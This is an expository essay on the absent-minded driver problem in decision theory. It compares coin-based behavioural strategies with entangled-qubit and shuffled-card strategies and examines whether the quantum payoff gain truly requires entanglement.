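# The quantum absent-minded driver: entanglement and imperfect recall

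## The absent-minded driver, random strategies and qubits

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory about a person who faces the same choice twice and cannot tell the first time from the second. The economists Piccione and Rubinstein introduced it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). It is a rare case of a decision problem with one agent and no opponent in which tossing a coin does better than any definite plan. In *Quantum entanglement, indistinguishability, and the absent-minded driver's problem* (2005), the physicists Cabello and Calsamiglia argued that entangled particles do better still, with an expected payoff of 2 where the best coin earns 4/3. Judging that claim requires understanding why the coin helps, and a little quantum physics.

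### The problem

A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and must spend the night in a motel at the end of the road, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this while he is still in the bar. Readers who find it implausible to lose count of two exits can think of the seventeenth instead, as Piccione and Rubinstein suggest. The driver wants to maximize his expected payoff, the average of the three values weighted by how likely each ending is.

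In game theory, an information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when choosing. The driver's two exits form one information set, so he must follow the same rule at both. Imperfect recall means that the agent forgets something he once knew or did. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard test, which lists the information sets the agent has visited and the actions he has taken on the way to each decision point. If two points in the same information set have different lists, he has forgotten something. The driver fails the test because the list for the first exit is empty, while the list for the second contains an earlier exit and a decision to drive on.

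Absent-mindedness is the form of imperfect recall in which one trip can pass through the same information set twice. It is stranger than ordinary forgetting, because someone who has forgotten by dinner what he heard at breakfast still knows that it is dinner. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), perfect recall amounts to never forgetting what one did or knew, and having an unambiguous past, present and future. The driver fails to meet even the last condition, since the exit in front of him could be the one he is still planning for or the one after it.

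Piccione and Rubinstein also forbid the driver any external device for keeping track. If he could drop a pebble on the dashboard at the first exit, he could tell the exits apart and the problem would disappear. The ban becomes important once anyone proposes leaving equipment at the exits.

A problem can have this structure without anyone having a faulty memory. The mathematician John Isbell, who studied such problems in 1957, thought of an organisation whose members share the same interests and act at different moments. Brandenburger and La Mura (2011), in *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals*, read the driver's problem the same way and give the example of two distracted cooks who have to flip a frittata exactly once. Neither cook knows whether the other has already flipped it. One flip is worth 4, two flips are worth 1 because the frittata is overcooked, and no flip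 is worth 0 because the eggs stay raw.

### What a coin can do

Without randomness, the driver has two plans. He can always exit, for a payoff of 0, or always continue, which takes him to the motel for a payoff of 1. Always continuing is the better of the two, but he would rather continue once and then exit. He can't follow that plan because he can't tell which exit he is at.

Suppose the driver tosses a coin in the bar to choose between the two plans. This is a mixed strategy, in which the agent picks a complete plan at random before starting. If he picks "always continue" with probability q, his expected payoff is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, which is never more than the 1 he gets by always continuing. In any decision problem with a single agent, with or without a good memory, a mixed strategy can't do better than the best single plan, because its expected payoff is an average of what the plans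 earn.

Tossing the coin at the exits works differently. A behavioural strategy fixes the probability of each action at an information set, and the agent randomises again at every visit. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, his trip can end in three ways.

| Where he ends up | Payoff | Chance | Chance when p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous area (exits at once) | 0 | 1 − p | 1/3 |
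| Home (continues, then exits) | 4 | p(1 − p) | 2/9 |
| Motel (continues twice) | 1 | p² | 4/9 |

His expected payoff is therefore 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This is a downward-opening parabola with slope 4 − 6p, so it peaks at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. A fair coin gives 5/4, and any p strictly between 1/3 and 1 gives a higher payoff than the motel plan.

Even with the best coin, the driver gets home on only two trips in nine and ends up in the dangerous area on one trip in three. He gets home only if the tosses come up "continue" and then "exit". Because the tosses are independent, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4 for any coin of this kind.

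Randomising helps the driver, although it is useless to a single agent in most decision problems. If no trip passes through an information set more than once, the expected payoff is a straight line in the probability of an action there, with everything else fixed. It is therefore highest when that probability is 0 or 1, which is a definite choice. The driver's p enters twice on the way to the motel, so his expected payoff is a curve that can peak in the middle. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a behavioural strategy can beat every definite plan only where there is absent-mindedness, a result they credit to Isbell forty years earlier. They also prove a converse, that in any tree with absent-mindedness, some choice of payoffs makes randomising strictly better.

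Brandenburger and La Mura also credit Isbell with observing that independent coins can help in such trees, which they name after him. They set out his argument on the driver's own tree, where two fair coins give an expected payoff of 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/4. Each coin supplies what they call a signal, the outcome of a device at a decision point. A signal doesn't affect the payoffs, but the agent can base his action on it. If the two signals always agree, the driver does the same thing at both exits, as if he had tossed once in the bar, and his maximum is again 1. The gain therefore depends on the signals being able to differ. They don't have to be independent for that, and Brandenburger and La Mura also consider exchangeable signals, whose joint distribution stays the same when their positions are swapped.

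The distinction between tossing a coin in the bar and tossing one on the road rarely matters to game theorists because of a theorem that Harold Kuhn published in 1953. As *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) restates it, a game has perfect recall exactly when every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches each point of the tree with the same probability. This equivalence fails for the driver. If he tosses a fair coin once in the bar, he ends up at the motel half the time and in the dangerous area half the time, and never gets home. He can't reproduce those odds by tossing a coin at each exit, because if he has some chance of taking each action, he will sometimes get home.

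### Second thoughts on the road

Piccione and Rubinstein built the example to pose a different puzzle. Suppose the driver has no coin and has planned always to continue. At an exit he reasons that he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, while his plan is worth 1. He now wants to abandon the plan he thought best in the bar, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed. A coin does not remove the difficulty. With p = 2/3 he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, which suggests a belief of 3/5 that he is at the first. If he then chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, he chooses 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox and that Piccione and Rubinstein had compared the two stages wrongly. They argued that a driver at one exit "can determine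 the action only there" (quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*), so he should keep the probability of continuing at the other exit fixed at 2/3 and ask what to do at this one. Exiting is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5, and continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein found this plausible but did not accept that it was the only way to understand the problem. The debate continues: Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend a probability of about 0.53 for continuing once the driver is at an exit, but they too keep 2/3 as the best plan in the bar. The quantum result is about the best plan. Cabello and Calsamiglia compare what the driver can expect from arrangements he makes before he leaves, and one can assess that comparison without deciding whether he should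 change his plan at an exit.

### Qubits, alone and in pairs

A qubit is a quantum system, such as the spin of an electron, that gives one of two results when measured. Physicists label the results 0 and 1, and for the driver 0 can stand for "continue" and 1 for "exit". They write the qubit's state as a combination such as √(2/3)|0⟩ + √(1/3)|1⟩, in which the squares of the two coefficients are the probabilities of the results, here 2/3 for 0 and 1/3 for 1. A detector's setting determines which property of the particle it measures, and measuring in a fixed basis means using the same setting every time. The driver has to do this, since he cannot choose a different setting for each exit without knowing which one he is at.

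In Cabello and Calsamiglia's scheme, the driver places one qubit at each exit before the trip. If both qubits are in the state just given and he measures each one in the fixed basis when he reaches it, he continues with probability 2/3 each time. His expected payoff is 4/3, the same as if he tossed a biased coin at each exit, so the qubits give him no advantage yet.

What makes qubits interesting is the behaviour of pairs. Write |01⟩ for a pair in which the qubit at the first exit gives 0 and the qubit at the second gives 1. Two separate quantum coins amount to a combination of all four possibilities, |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩, with odds of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The singlet is a different state of the pair:

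(|01⟩ − |10⟩)/√2

Squaring the coefficients gives odds of 1/2 for |01⟩ and 1/2 for |10⟩. There is no |00⟩ term and no |11⟩ term. Each result alone is a fair coin, and the two results always differ. (The minus sign has no effect on these odds. It matters when the detectors use other settings: provided both use the same one, the results still always differ.)

No two separate qubit states can produce the singlet, which has |01⟩ and |10⟩ terms but no |00⟩ term. In the product (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(c|0⟩ + d|1⟩), the coefficient of |00⟩ is ac, so either a or c must be zero. But if a is zero, the |01⟩ term also vanishes, and if c is zero, the |10⟩ term does.

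The singlet is therefore entangled, but the general definition of entanglement must also cover mixtures. *Approximation of the Nearest Classical-Classical State to a Quantum State* (2023) defines a separable state as a probabilistic mixture of separate states of the parts. Any other joint state is entangled. If a technician tosses a coin out of sight and prepares the pair as |01⟩ after heads and |10⟩ after tails, the resulting state is separable, even though its two results always differ in the fixed basis, as the singlet's do. Only other detector settings can distinguish the two states. With both detectors at right angles to the original direction, the singlet's results still always differ, while the technician's pairs agree half the time.

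Entanglement does not guarantee correlated results in the fixed basis, either. *Experimental Quantum Computation with Nuclear Spins in Liquid Solution* gives the example (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ − |11⟩)/2, which is entangled because it does not factor into two one-qubit states. Yet each of the four pairs of results has probability 1/4, as with two independent fair coins. A driver who used this state in the fixed basis would earn 5/4 on average, less than he gets from a well-weighted coin.

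The reduced state describes one qubit of a group taken alone and fixes the odds of every measurement on that qubit. *Holistic logical arguments in quantum computation* (2016) points out that one can have maximal information about an entangled pair but less than maximal information about each part, and that knowing the parts separately is not enough to rebuild the whole. In the singlet, an extreme case, both qubits have the same reduced state, which gives even odds under every detector setting, so the driver can learn nothing about which exit he has reached by measuring the qubit in front of him.

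## How an entangled pair raises the payoff from 4/3 to 2

Measuring the two particles of a singlet along the same axis always gives opposite results, which suits a driver who wants to continue once and then exit. Cabello and Calsamiglia argue that he may use such a pair without breaking the rules of the problem. They begin by asking what physical object an absent-minded driver could toss.

### From coins to qubits

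The best behavioural strategy, worth 4/3, requires a fresh random choice at each exit. The driver cannot carry a coin, because he could use it, like the pebble on the dashboard, to keep track of the exits. So he has to leave a coin at each exit before the trip starts.

Two coins by the roadside raise a different difficulty, because real coins are complicated enough that the driver could tell them apart by examining them closely. He could use a scratch on one, for example, to identify the intersection. Cabello and Calsamiglia therefore replace the coins with identical physical systems, made of the same particles in the same state.

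The toss is also a problem because, in classical physics, the state of the coin and the way the driver tosses it determine how it lands. He controls both, so in principle he could fix the results before he leaves the bar. Quantum mechanics can avoid this problem. Theorems by John Bell and others show that, under some general assumptions, the results of certain quantum measurements don't exist until the measurements are made. So the driver leaves a qubit at each intersection and measures it when he arrives.

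### What the driver may leave at the exits

Cabello and Calsamiglia make two assumptions. Indistinguishability means that the driver cannot use any experiment at an intersection to learn which one it is. Absent-mindedness means that he forgets only whether he has already passed an intersection. Because he remembers everything else, including how he set up the equipment, indistinguishability is a demanding requirement. The result of an experiment must not reveal his position even when he combines it with all his other knowledge.

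These assumptions restrict the qubits in three ways. First, both must have the same reduced state. Otherwise the driver could place a qubit in state |0⟩ at the first exit and one in state |1⟩ at the second, then measure the qubit at each exit to learn where he was. He would continue at the first, exit at the second and collect 4 on every trip. Equal reduced states imply the simpler equal-marginals condition, that each signal, taken alone and before the trip, has the same odds at every intersection. Most of the calculations below need only this condition.

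The driver also may not use a mixture of pairs whose two qubits are in different states, such as the pairs the technician prepared as |01⟩ or |10⟩ by tossing a coin. Averaged over the toss, the two qubits have the same reduced state, but on any particular trip one is in state |0⟩ and the other in state |1⟩. A driver who knew how the coin had landed could tell the intersections apart by measuring. Cabello and Calsamiglia exclude such mixtures because nobody can guarantee that the driver doesn't know the result of the toss.

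Finally, the driver may not send information from one intersection to the other, or to anything else in the outside world. Otherwise, he could leave a message at the first exit and look for it at the second. He can't use entangled qubits to send a message, because for someone who hasn't learned the result of measuring one qubit, the odds of each result on the other are unchanged.

### The singlet strategy

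The driver leaves one qubit of a singlet at each intersection. On half of his trips, measuring the first qubit gives 1, so he exits into the dangerous area, with a payoff of 0. On the other half, the result is 0 and he continues. The second qubit is then certain to give 1, so he takes the second exit and gets home, with a payoff of 4. His expected payoff is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2.

With the entangled pair, the driver never ends up at the motel, whereas with the best coin he ends up there on four trips in nine. He gets home on half of his trips instead of two in nine, but he also lands in the dangerous area, the worst ending, on half of them instead of a third.

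Kak (2017), in *The Absent-Minded Driver Problem Redux*, describes the same strategy with a plus sign in place of the singlet's minus sign and also obtains a payoff of 2.

### Why no permitted plan earns more than 2

Cabello and Calsamiglia prove that 2 is the maximum payoff under their rules. The driver knows the complete state of the world before he leaves, so they treat that state as pure, meaning that it is not a statistical mixture. On the road he can act only on the qubit in front of him, and he has to treat both qubits alike because he can't tell which one he has reached. Turning both detectors to a new setting has the same effect as rotating both qubits instead. The driver therefore loses nothing by keeping the detectors fixed and choosing only the starting state.

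That state assigns a probability to each of the result strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first digit is the result at the first exit, and 1 again means "exit". The probability of a 1 is P(10) + P(11) at the first exit and P(01) + P(11) at the second. The equal-marginals condition makes these sums equal, so the good string 01 and the bad string 10 must be equally likely.

Every permitted plan is therefore a blend of three basic ones:

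- always continue (00), worth 1
- always exit (11), worth 0
- the anticorrelated pair (01 and 10, half the time each), worth 2

A blend earns a weighted average of these three values, which can't exceed 2. If a is the probability of 00 and d the probability of 11, the expected payoff is

a × 1 + d × 0 + (1 − a − d) × 2 = 2 − a − 2d.

The formula also covers independent coins. With a 2/3 chance of continuing, a is 4/9 and d is 1/9, so the payoff is 2 − 4/9 − 2/9 = 4/3. Even the best coin falls short of the maximum of 2 because its two results sometimes agree, and reaching 2 requires them to differ every time. Frąckiewicz (2010), in *Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall*, studied another quantum version of the problem and did not expect any protocol to give the driver a higher payoff than this one.

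### Three intersections

With a third exit, the best state depends on the payoffs. Cabello and Calsamiglia analyze a highway with one variable payoff, n. Their reported optimal values correspond to exits worth 0, n and 4, in that order, and the motel at the end can still be worth 1. There are now eight strings of results. The equal-marginals condition leaves seven extreme plans, which are permitted plans that are not blends of other permitted plans. The strings within each plan are equally likely.

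| Strings | Where the trips end | Payoff | Payoff when n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Motel | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | First exit | 0 | 0 |
| 001, 110 | Third or first exit | 2 | 2 |
| 010, 101 | Second or first exit | n/2 | 2.5 |
| 011, 100 | Second or first exit | n/2 | 2.5 |
| 001, 010, 100 | Any of the three exits | (4 + n)/3 | 3 |
| 011, 101, 110 | Second exit once, first exit twice | n/3 | 1.67 |

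When n is between 0 and 2, the second exit is hardly worth taking, and the best plan ignores it. The driver prepares three qubits in the Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) state:

(|001⟩ + |110⟩)/√2

Half the time the driver continues twice and takes the third exit, and half the time he takes the first exit, so he earns 2 on average.

Between 2 and 8, both of the later exits are worth including. The driver then uses the W state, in which exactly one qubit gives 1 and each is equally likely to be that one:

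(|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩)/√3

The driver takes each exit on a third of his trips and earns (4 + n)/3. When n is above 8, the second exit is so valuable that including the third would lower his average. He goes back to a GHZ-type state, (|011⟩ + |100⟩)/√2, which splits his trips between the first two exits and earns n/2. Neighbouring plans tie at the boundaries, where both earn 2 at n = 2 and 4 at n = 8.

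Take n = 5. The W state earns (0 + 5 + 4)/3 = 3. A driver who tosses a coin with probability p of continuing at each exit earns

5p(1 − p) + 4p²(1 − p) + p³ = 5p − p² − 3p³.

The coin's expected payoff is highest at p ≈ 0.64, where it is about 2.00. The driver then leaves at the worthless first exit on about 36% of his trips, only slightly more often than with the W state. The larger difference is that he ends up at the motel on about 27% of trips with the coin and never with the W state. Cabello and Calsamiglia report that entangled states beat both coins and definite plans for every positive n.

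### Any number of intersections

With N intersections there are 2^N strings of results. The driver chooses a probability for each string. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, and the total probability of the strings with a 1 at a given intersection must be the same for every intersection. His expected payoff is the sum of each string's payoff multiplied by its probability. The requirements and the payoff are all linear in the probabilities, so finding the best plan is a linear programme, a standard optimisation problem that software can solve for any given payoffs. The permitted plans form a many-sided solid, and at least one of its corners is always an optimal plan. Cabello and Calsamiglia note that every corner except "always continue" and "always exit" requires an entangled state.

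Listing all the extreme plans is harder than finding the best one for given payoffs, and the two physicists had no general description of them. They knew that exchanging 0s and 1s throughout an extreme plan produces another one, and that the strings need not be equally likely when N exceeds 3. To generate the list, they turned to the theory of games in which players form coalitions. A balanced collection is a set of coalitions with positive weights such that the weights of the coalitions containing any one player add up to 1. If the players are the intersections, each string is the coalition of intersections where the result is 1. Every extreme plan except "always continue", whose coalition is empty, then corresponds to a minimal balanced collection, which is one that contains no smaller balanced collection. Bezalel Peleg's inductive method, published in 1965, builds the minimal balanced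 collections for N players from those for N − 1.

Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter (2025), in *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics*, carried out Peleg's method for up to seven players. One of their four-player examples, translated into results at the exits, has unequal probabilities. It gives 1100, 1010 and 1001 a probability of 1/5 each and 0111 a probability of 2/5, so the chance of a 1 is 3/5 at every exit. The number of minimal balanced collections grows quickly, from 6 for three players to 42 for four, 1,292 for five and 132,422,036 for seven, according to Laplace Mermoud and Popoli (2024) in *Combinatorics on Social Configurations*. Bludov and Zuev (2025), in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, and Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026), in *On the closest balanced game*, independently proved that this number approaches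 2^(N² − N + 1)/N! for large N.

Little of this list matters to the driver, because his payoff depends only on where he first gets a 1. He leaves at the first exit whenever the first qubit gives 1. To leave at a later exit, he needs a 1 there, which is no more likely, and a 0 at every earlier exit. So no permitted plan takes him to any later exit more often than to the first. Every such plan has the same payoff as a random mix of trips to the motel and even splits between the first exit and some group of later ones. His best payoff is therefore the larger of two values. One is the value of the motel, and the other is the average of the first exit and the best later exits, added from most to least valuable while the average rises. With exits worth 0, 5 and 4, the averages are 0, then 2.5, then 3.

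This shortcut also fixes a gap in the original proof. The qubits' reduced states must be equal so that their odds match under every detector setting, and equal odds in the fixed basis do not guarantee this. Cabello and Calsamiglia argue that extreme plans meet this requirement because no extreme plan contains two strings that differ at only one intersection. This claim about strings holds for three intersections but fails for five. The strings 11001, 10101, 10010, 01111 and 01110, with probability 1/5 each, form an extreme plan, and the last two differ only at the fifth intersection. If the driver superposed these strings, another detector setting would distinguish the fifth qubit from the rest.

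He can avoid such plans with an even split. For each later exit he wants to include, he takes a string with a single 1, at that exit. He then adds one string with 1s at the first exit and every exit he has left out. Each intersection has a 1 in exactly one string, and any two strings differ in at least two places. The reduced states are therefore equal, and he can reach the best permitted payoff for any number of exits.

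### The case against classical devices

Two ordinary devices that always gave opposite results would send the driver to the same places as the singlet, with the same probabilities. Cabello and Calsamiglia considered several devices of this kind and rejected them all.

One candidate is a pair of pseudo-random number generators, programs whose output looks random but follows from a starting number called the seed. The driver could set them to produce opposite outputs. But he could also know the seed, work out both outputs while still in the bar, and then recognise each intersection by its output. The two physicists allow that someone might defend pseudo-random generators as a substitute for independent coins, but they consider a correlated pair much harder to defend, because correlating the outputs takes a mechanism that can reproduce them, and the driver could predict what it will do.

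Another candidate uses a single qubit for the randomness and a classical mechanism to produce the opposite result at the other intersection. Cabello and Calsamiglia object that any classical mechanism that can give different results at the two intersections introduces a difference between them. The driver could also use the mechanism to send information from one intersection to the other, which their rules forbid.

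Both objections concern what the driver might have arranged to know. If the objects are classically correlated, which object will give which result is settled before the trip, and nobody can rule out that he knows it. According to quantum mechanics, a pure entangled state is the most complete description of the qubits, so there is no further fact for him to discover, however much he knows about the rest of the universe. Cabello and Calsamiglia conclude that the laws of physics keep the intersections indistinguishable, and that two qubits in the singlet state are the simplest way to earn a payoff of 2.

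## Whether the gain needs entanglement

Brandenburger and La Mura reach the same payoff of 2 in this decision tree without any quantum physics. They give the driver two classical coins with exchangeable results that always differ, landing heads then tails on half of his trips and tails then heads on the other half. He continues on heads and exits on tails, so he earns 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2 on average, compared with 5/4 with two independent fair coins.

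### Two shuffled cards

A pair of cards works the same way as coins that always land on opposite sides, and is easier to picture. Suppose a friend of the driver shuffles a CONTINUE card and an EXIT card and leaves one face down at each exit. The driver turns over the card he finds and follows it.

A shuffled pair of cards gives the same results with the same probabilities as measuring the singlet in one fixed basis, which is the only detector setting the driver uses. Cabello and Calsamiglia's proof that 2 is the maximum depends only on the probabilities of what they call "classical instruction sets". Shuffling the cards amounts to choosing randomly between two such sets, so 2 is also the maximum for the cards, and they reach it.

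The qubits can't do better than classical signals here because the driver makes one fixed measurement at each exit. Brandenburger and La Mura use a criterion that goes back to the philosopher Arthur Fine, under which signals are classical if a single joint probability distribution covers the results of all the measurements that anyone might make. Entangled particles can violate this criterion when someone chooses between incompatible measurements on the same particle, as happens in some other decision problems where quantum signals beat all classical ones. The driver has no such choice, so the probabilities of 00, 01, 10 and 11 already form the joint distribution, and his friend can reproduce it with cards.

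A payoff of 2 had already come up in the 1997 debate. Itzhak Gilboa had proposed treating the driver as two independent agents, each equally likely to act first. Chance shuffles the agents in this game as the friend shuffles the cards. Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that the game has an equilibrium in which one agent exits, the other continues, and the payoff is 2. They added that the driver cannot achieve this payoff in the original problem. This is true because a behavioural strategy allows only independent draws. A driver with any correlated pair, whether of cards or qubits, does not face quite the same problem.

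### What the driver may know

The 2005 paper's answer to the cards is that a driver who knows everything before the trip could know their order. He would then get home every time, for a payoff of 4, by following the cards when CONTINUE came first and doing the opposite when EXIT came first. That would clearly break the rules, so it matters whether he is allowed this knowledge in the problem.

Piccione and Rubinstein's description allows a shuffle that the driver doesn't observe. Their driver knows the road, the payoffs and his own absent-mindedness, but their formal model also allows chance moves, for which the decision maker initially knows only the probabilities. In one of their examples, chance picks one of two branches, and the decision maker cannot tell at his information set which one it picked. An unobserved shuffle is a chance move of this kind.

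Cabello and Calsamiglia base their stronger assumption on the premise that the driver can remember everything except whether he has passed an intersection. But he can remember only what he has learned, just as a man with a perfect memory can't remember the shuffle if he was out of the room when it happened.

One possible reply is that the exits should be indistinguishable even in principle, and that this shouldn't depend on the driver having been out of the room. The singlet has an advantage here, since according to quantum mechanics there is no order for anyone to know before the trip. But this advantage may not require entanglement. The friend could wait until the driver has left the bar, measure a single qubit, and use the result to decide which card goes where before the driver reaches the first exit. The order then doesn't exist while the driver is planning, so he can't know it.

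The 2005 paper raises two objections to combining a single qubit with a classical mechanism. The one about sending information doesn't apply to cards already lying at the exits, because nothing the driver does at the first exit changes the card at the second. The other objection still holds, because on any given trip the exits hold different cards and the friend knows which is where. The cards therefore fail Cabello and Calsamiglia's test, under which any information about the rest of the universe counts as available to the driver.

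Taken literally, however, the test also excludes the singlet. A driver who knew the time and his own speed could work out which exit he had reached, whatever was lying beside the road. We therefore have to assume he lacks access to some facts, and it is hard to see why the order of two cards can't be one of them.

Some correlated devices do break the original rules. A reader commenting on Steve Landsburg's blog post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2010) suggested putting a coin on the passenger seat with a random side up. At each exit the driver leaves the highway if he sees tails. If he sees heads, he turns the coin over and continues. This also earns 2, but turning the coin over records that he has passed an exit. If he started it heads up, he would get home every time. Piccione and Rubinstein's ban on external memory devices rules out this coin. It doesn't obviously rule out the cards, which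 stay as the friend left them until the driver turns them over and carry no record from one exit to the next.

### Unequal resources

Kak objects to the comparison itself because entanglement, he writes, is a resource "way more than what is available to the driver" who uses only classical computation. The payoffs partly support his objection. Independent coins can achieve at most 4/3 and correlated signals at most 2, so the gap measures the value of correlation. In any case, which devices the driver may have is a modelling choice. Piccione and Rubinstein were reluctant to allow him even a coin, and wrote that the availability of random elements "is not at all obvious".

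Kak's own way of making the comparison fair is less convincing. He suggests that a classical driver would do as well as the quantum one if the car kept track of the exit number. That driver would do much better, since he could continue at the first exit, leave at the second and collect 4 on every trip.

The same problem affects the strategy Kak proposes as an improvement on the coin. This strategy is meant to take the driver to each of k destinations equally often. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1/k, at the second with probability 1/(k − 1), and so on. The original highway has three destinations, counting the motel, so he leaves with probability 1/3 at the first exit and 1/2 at the second. He then reaches each destination with probability 1/3, and his expected payoff is (0 + 4 + 1)/3 = 5/3.

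The driver has to know which exit he is at to apply a different probability at each one. Kak acknowledges that the method assumes an "additional capacity of keeping track of the number of exits". He designed it for a driver who doesn't know the payoffs and so has reason to spread his trips evenly. A driver who knows the payoffs and can count exits should pass the first exit and take the second.

Cards can produce the same odds without a count. The friend shuffles two CONTINUE cards and one EXIT card, leaves one at each exit and keeps the third. The first exit has the EXIT card with probability 1/3. If it doesn't, the second exit has it with probability 1/2. The driver earns 5/3 on average while following the same rule at both exits, so a shuffled pack is a fairer classical comparison for the qubits than a count. The best pack has one EXIT card and one CONTINUE card.

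### Equal odds and exchangeable signals

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the exits must be indistinguishable, but they state this requirement differently. Cabello and Calsamiglia's rules imply equal marginals, which excludes laying a CONTINUE card and an EXIT card in a fixed order.

Brandenburger and La Mura require signals within one information set to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping exits leaves the joint distribution unchanged. With two exits, this is equivalent to giving each exit the same chance of a 1, because both requirements hold exactly when 01 and 10 are equally likely. With three exits, exchangeability is the stronger requirement. The GHZ plan produces 001 half the time and 110 half the time, so each exit has an even chance of a 1. But swapping the second and third exits would give 010 and 101, which the plan never produces, so its signals are not exchangeable. The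 W plan produces a single 1 that is equally likely to be at any exit, so it meets both requirements.

The choice affects some of the payoffs for three exits. An exchangeable plan must give equal probability to all strings with the same number of 1s. When the exits are worth 0, n and 4 and the motel is worth 1, the best such plan for any positive n is the W plan, worth (4 + n)/3. At n = 1 the W plan is worth 5/3 and the GHZ plan 2. At n = 10 the W plan is worth 14/3 and a GHZ-type plan 5. For n between 2 and 8, the W plan is the best permitted plan, so requiring exchangeability does not lower the driver's payoff.

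Whichever of the two requirements one adopts, the gain does not need entanglement. Cards can reproduce any probability distribution over the strings, so they can match the payoff of any plan that meets the requirement. To reproduce the GHZ plan, for example, the friend tosses a coin out of sight and lays the cards as CONTINUE, CONTINUE, EXIT after heads and as EXIT, EXIT, CONTINUE after tails.

### What a signal reveals on arrival

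A stronger requirement is that the signal reveal nothing about the driver's location once he has arrived. This is closest to the stated aim of both papers, and it matches the wording of the indistinguishability assumption in the 2005 paper.

Brandenburger and La Mura illustrate a similar concern with a team of two, Ann and Bob, who each have a coin. Bob doesn't know whether Ann has moved before him. Suppose his coin always lands heads if someone has already tossed Ann's, and tails otherwise. The team's best expected payoff then rises from 5/3 to 2, because Bob can infer from his coin whether Ann has moved. To exclude such cases, they require each coin to have the same odds whether or not anyone tosses the other, and the gain then disappears.

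Neither paper works out what the stronger requirement would do to the driver's payoff, so the following calculation is not theirs. Let q be the chance that he gets CONTINUE at the first exit, and let r be the chance that he gets CONTINUE at the second, given that he has arrived there. If he follows the signals, he gets home with probability q(1 − r) and ends up at the motel with probability qr. His expected payoff is

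4q(1 − r) + qr = q(4 − 3r).

If the signal reveals nothing on arrival, CONTINUE must be as likely at the second exit as at the first, so r = q. The payoff is then 4q − 3q², the same as with independent coins, and its maximum is 4/3. If r is greater than q, the payoff is lower for the same q. The driver can therefore earn more than 4/3 only if r is less than q. But then CONTINUE is more likely at the first exit than at the second, so seeing it is evidence that he is at the first, and seeing EXIT is evidence that he is at the second.

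| What the driver uses | q | r | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coins, weighted 2/3 for CONTINUE | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Two CONTINUE cards and one EXIT card, shuffled | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/3 |
| One card of each kind, shuffled, or the singlet | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| A count of the exits | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The argument does not depend on how the signals arise. Under every plan with an expected payoff above 4/3, classical or quantum, the driver gets evidence of his location.

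If the driver sees CONTINUE, he knows that he is at the first exit, because he always gets EXIT when he reaches the second. This is consistent with the equal marginals of the singlet. Before the trip, the second qubit is as likely to give CONTINUE as the first, but it would do so only on trips where the first qubit gives EXIT, and on those trips the driver never reaches the second.

Half of the driver's trips include one stop, where he sees EXIT, and the other half include two, where he sees CONTINUE and then EXIT. He sees CONTINUE only at the first intersection, so he knows exactly where he is at one stop in three. This contradicts Cabello and Calsamiglia's conclusion that their entangled states guarantee that the driver "cannot determine at what intersection he is during his trip".

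The singlet removes the driver's absent-mindedness in the technical sense. Brandenburger and La Mura represent the signals by splitting his information set in two, one for each result. Since the singlet's results always differ, no trip passes through either new set twice. The driver still has imperfect recall, but of the more ordinary kind. Following the signal is then a deterministic plan, and by Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem he can't earn more than 2 by also randomising.

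A defender of the 2005 result could say that the rule concerns the devices as prepared and was never meant to stop the driver from inferring something from having reached an exit. Someone who found one of the qubits without having travelled the road would learn nothing from it about which exit it was at. The driver learns more because he also knows that he has followed his plan and got this far. The original problem allows some inferences of this kind. Piccione and Rubinstein let the decision maker form beliefs about where he is within an information set, and note that a driver who has decided to exit can conclude that any intersection he reaches is the first.

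That driver doesn't learn his location from a device, so the precedent isn't exact, but the reply seems reasonable. However, it applies equally to the cards. A single card is as likely to be CONTINUE as EXIT at either exit, and the driver learns his location from it only by taking his arrival into account. Cards and qubits therefore both earn 2 if the rule permits such inferences, and if it forbids them, neither is allowed and he earns 4/3. The cards differ from the qubits only under the further assumption that he might know the cards' order.

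### Would the driver follow the signal?

Seeing a signal might make the driver want to abandon the plan if it gives him evidence of his location. After CONTINUE he has no reason to, because he knows he is at the first exit, where exiting is worth 0 and continuing takes him home for a payoff of 4.

When he sees EXIT, he should consider the two exits equally likely, because the singlet gives this result once per trip, at the first exit on half of the trips and at the second on the other half. Obeying is therefore worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. If he continues instead, he ends up at the motel in both cases, which is worth 1. From the second exit he drives straight there, and from the first he reaches the second exit, sees CONTINUE and drives on. He therefore does better to obey.

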